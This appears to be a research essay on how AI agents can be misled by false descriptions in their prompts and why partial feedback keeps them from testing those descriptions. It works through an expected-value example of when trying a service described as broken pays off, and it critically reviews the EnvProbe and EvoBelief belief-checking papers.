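An agent's actions affect what evidence it gets, whereas a language model continuing a list of die rolls gets the same evidence whatever it predicts. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* separates experiments with full feedback, where people also see what the other option would have paid, from those with partial feedback, where they see only the result of their own choice. Under partial feedback, each choice determines both the person's reward and what they learn.

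Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave participants full feedback, so someone who avoided a button because of its low label still saw it pay out 80 percent of the time. An agent usually gets only partial feedback, because it sees the result of the call it made but not of the one it decided against. If it avoids an option because of a description, it may never collect the evidence that would refute the description.

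Suppose an agent can look up customer records through either of two services. Service A finds the record half the time. Service B finds it 90 percent of the time, but the prompt describes B as broken. An agent that relies on the prompt uses A for all 1,000 of its lookups and finds about 500 records, when B would have found about 900. Its log contains no evidence against the description because the agent never tried B. A model that later reads the log might see about 500 successes for A and none for B, and take this as further evidence that B is broken.

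A little doubt does not prevent this. Suppose the agent gives the description a 10 percent chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, considers every success rate for B equally likely. The probability that B finds the next record is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, compared with 50 percent for A. An agent that always picks the option with the better immediate prospects will choose A every time, even though it follows Cromwell's rule by allowing that the description could be wrong.

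Trying B can still be worthwhile because of what the agent would learn. One attempt costs it 0.45 of a record on average, the difference between 50 and 5 percent. If the attempt succeeds, B can't be broken, and its expected success rate rises to two thirds. The agent would then switch and gain about one sixth of a record on each remaining lookup. If q is the probability that the description is wrong and N is the number of lookups left after the attempt, trying B pays when

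(q/2) × N/6 > 1/2 − q/2, or N > 6(1 − q)/q

| Probability that the description is wrong | Remaining lookups that justify one attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 6 |
| 10% | more than 54 |
| 1% | more than 594 |
| 0 | never |

With 1,000 lookups ahead, even an agent that is 99 percent confident in the description should try B once. B would succeed nine times out of ten in this example, so an agent that tried B first, and went back to A for good if that attempt failed, would find about 860 records on average instead of 500.

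False warnings last longer than false recommendations because they stop the agent from testing them. If the prompt praised a broken service, the agent would use it, see it fail and soon have reason to switch.

A passive predictor does not have this problem. Given a log of someone else using B ten times and succeeding nine times, it would give up the description unless it had been certain of it. Nearly all the experiments on coins, dice and numbers put a ready-made list of samples in the prompt, so they can show how a model uses contrary evidence but not whether it would have gathered any.

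### Checking a belief before acting on it

One remedy is to make the agent spend some of its steps on checks. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a method called EnvProbe for agents that keep a list of beliefs about their environment, for example which tools are available or which doors are open. Before each action, the method gives every belief i a score

ρᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢ + sᵢ + uᵢ

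where c is the belief's importance to the task, d is how much the planned action depends on it, s is the time since the last check and u is the model's own stated uncertainty. If the highest score exceeds a threshold and the budget for checks isn't used up, the agent looks up the true value, corrects the belief and plans again. Each check takes a step that the agent could have spent on the task.

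Song and Cai tested this with GPT-4o mini, an old model, in three simulated worlds that changed while the agent worked. Their main measure was the share of the agent's beliefs that were correct at the end. In the world of interdependent tools, this share was 43 percent with EnvProbe and 31 percent with checks at regular intervals. In the other two worlds, which involved locations and routes, the figures were 34 and 30 percent.

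The abstract also claims a substantial improvement over making no checks, but the only score given for agents that made no checks is higher than EnvProbe's. In the two spatial worlds, these agents ended with 39 percent of their beliefs correct. The two scores may come from different sets of runs, since another method's score varies between comparisons, but the published figures still don't show that checking works better than not checking.

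Leaving the importance of a belief out of the score reduced belief accuracy in the tool world from 43 to 27 percent. Leaving out the model's stated uncertainty raised accuracy to 49 percent but cut the share of completed tasks from 20.5 to 8.2 percent.

An agent's stated uncertainty would be a particularly poor guide to errors in a briefing. Song and Cai point out that an agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure about can't find the errors it holds with confidence. A false statement in a prompt is likely to produce confident errors, since the prompt gives the agent no reason to doubt it. The beliefs in these experiments went out of date as the world changed, so the experiments did not test whether agents miss errors that come from a false briefing.

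### A record that observations can revise

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of how the environment responds to actions. Each entry has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens", so the agent can test it. When an outcome contradicts the model's prediction, the system adds one or more possible explanations as hypotheses. It uses a hypothesis in planning only after further evidence from separate episodes supports it, not counting the event that suggested it. If the system later finds counterexamples, it narrows or retires the rule. The language model's weights never change.

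In a simulated household, for example, the model predicted that it could cool a mug with the fridge from across the kitchen. An agent without learned rules tried this, but it had no effect, and the agent did not finish the task within its 50-decision limit. EvoBelief had learned on earlier tasks that the agent must stand at the open fridge with the object in hand, and it finished in ten decisions.

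The test that comes closest to studying an outdated description used a small grid world with a locked door and three keys. The red key matched the door but never opened it. Only the blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and only the green one for the next 20, and the agent was not told about the change. Two versions of the test added another hidden rule. The table shows the share of episodes Claude Haiku 4.5 solved before and after the switch.

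| Version | No learned rules | WorldEvolver (earlier system) | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| Door needs a second try with empty hands | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |
| Milder control | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |

The figures in the first two rows come from runs that the researchers also used for development. On three new sets of random layouts, EvoBelief solved 70 percent of episodes, compared with 1 percent for the agent without learned rules.

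An ablation supports the argument about self-chosen evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiments that the agent runs on purpose, leaving only what it noticed while pursuing its task, the agent never gathered enough support for the critical rules and succeeded about as often as the agent without learned rules. Experiments also mattered in a harder test, in which the agent had to work out a numerical law from its own measurements and use it to set a reactor. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 easier cases and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other methods completed none.

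In EvoBelief, ordinary program code does much of the belief revision. In the household and grid worlds, the code derives the rules from recorded outcomes and applies them without querying the model. The results therefore show that an agent can recover from wrong beliefs when a separate system manages the evidence, as with the formula Huang used for coins, but not that the language model would have revised those beliefs unaided.

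The wrong beliefs also came from the model's training or from rules that had stopped being true, and EvoBelief's record starts empty. A designer could enter a briefing in it as untested hypotheses. The agent could then act on a statement only after its own evidence supported it, which would limit the damage from a false briefing but delay the benefit of a true one. Testing a warning such as "service B is broken" might only lead to one failed lookup, but the agent should not test a warning that a command deletes the database by running the command.
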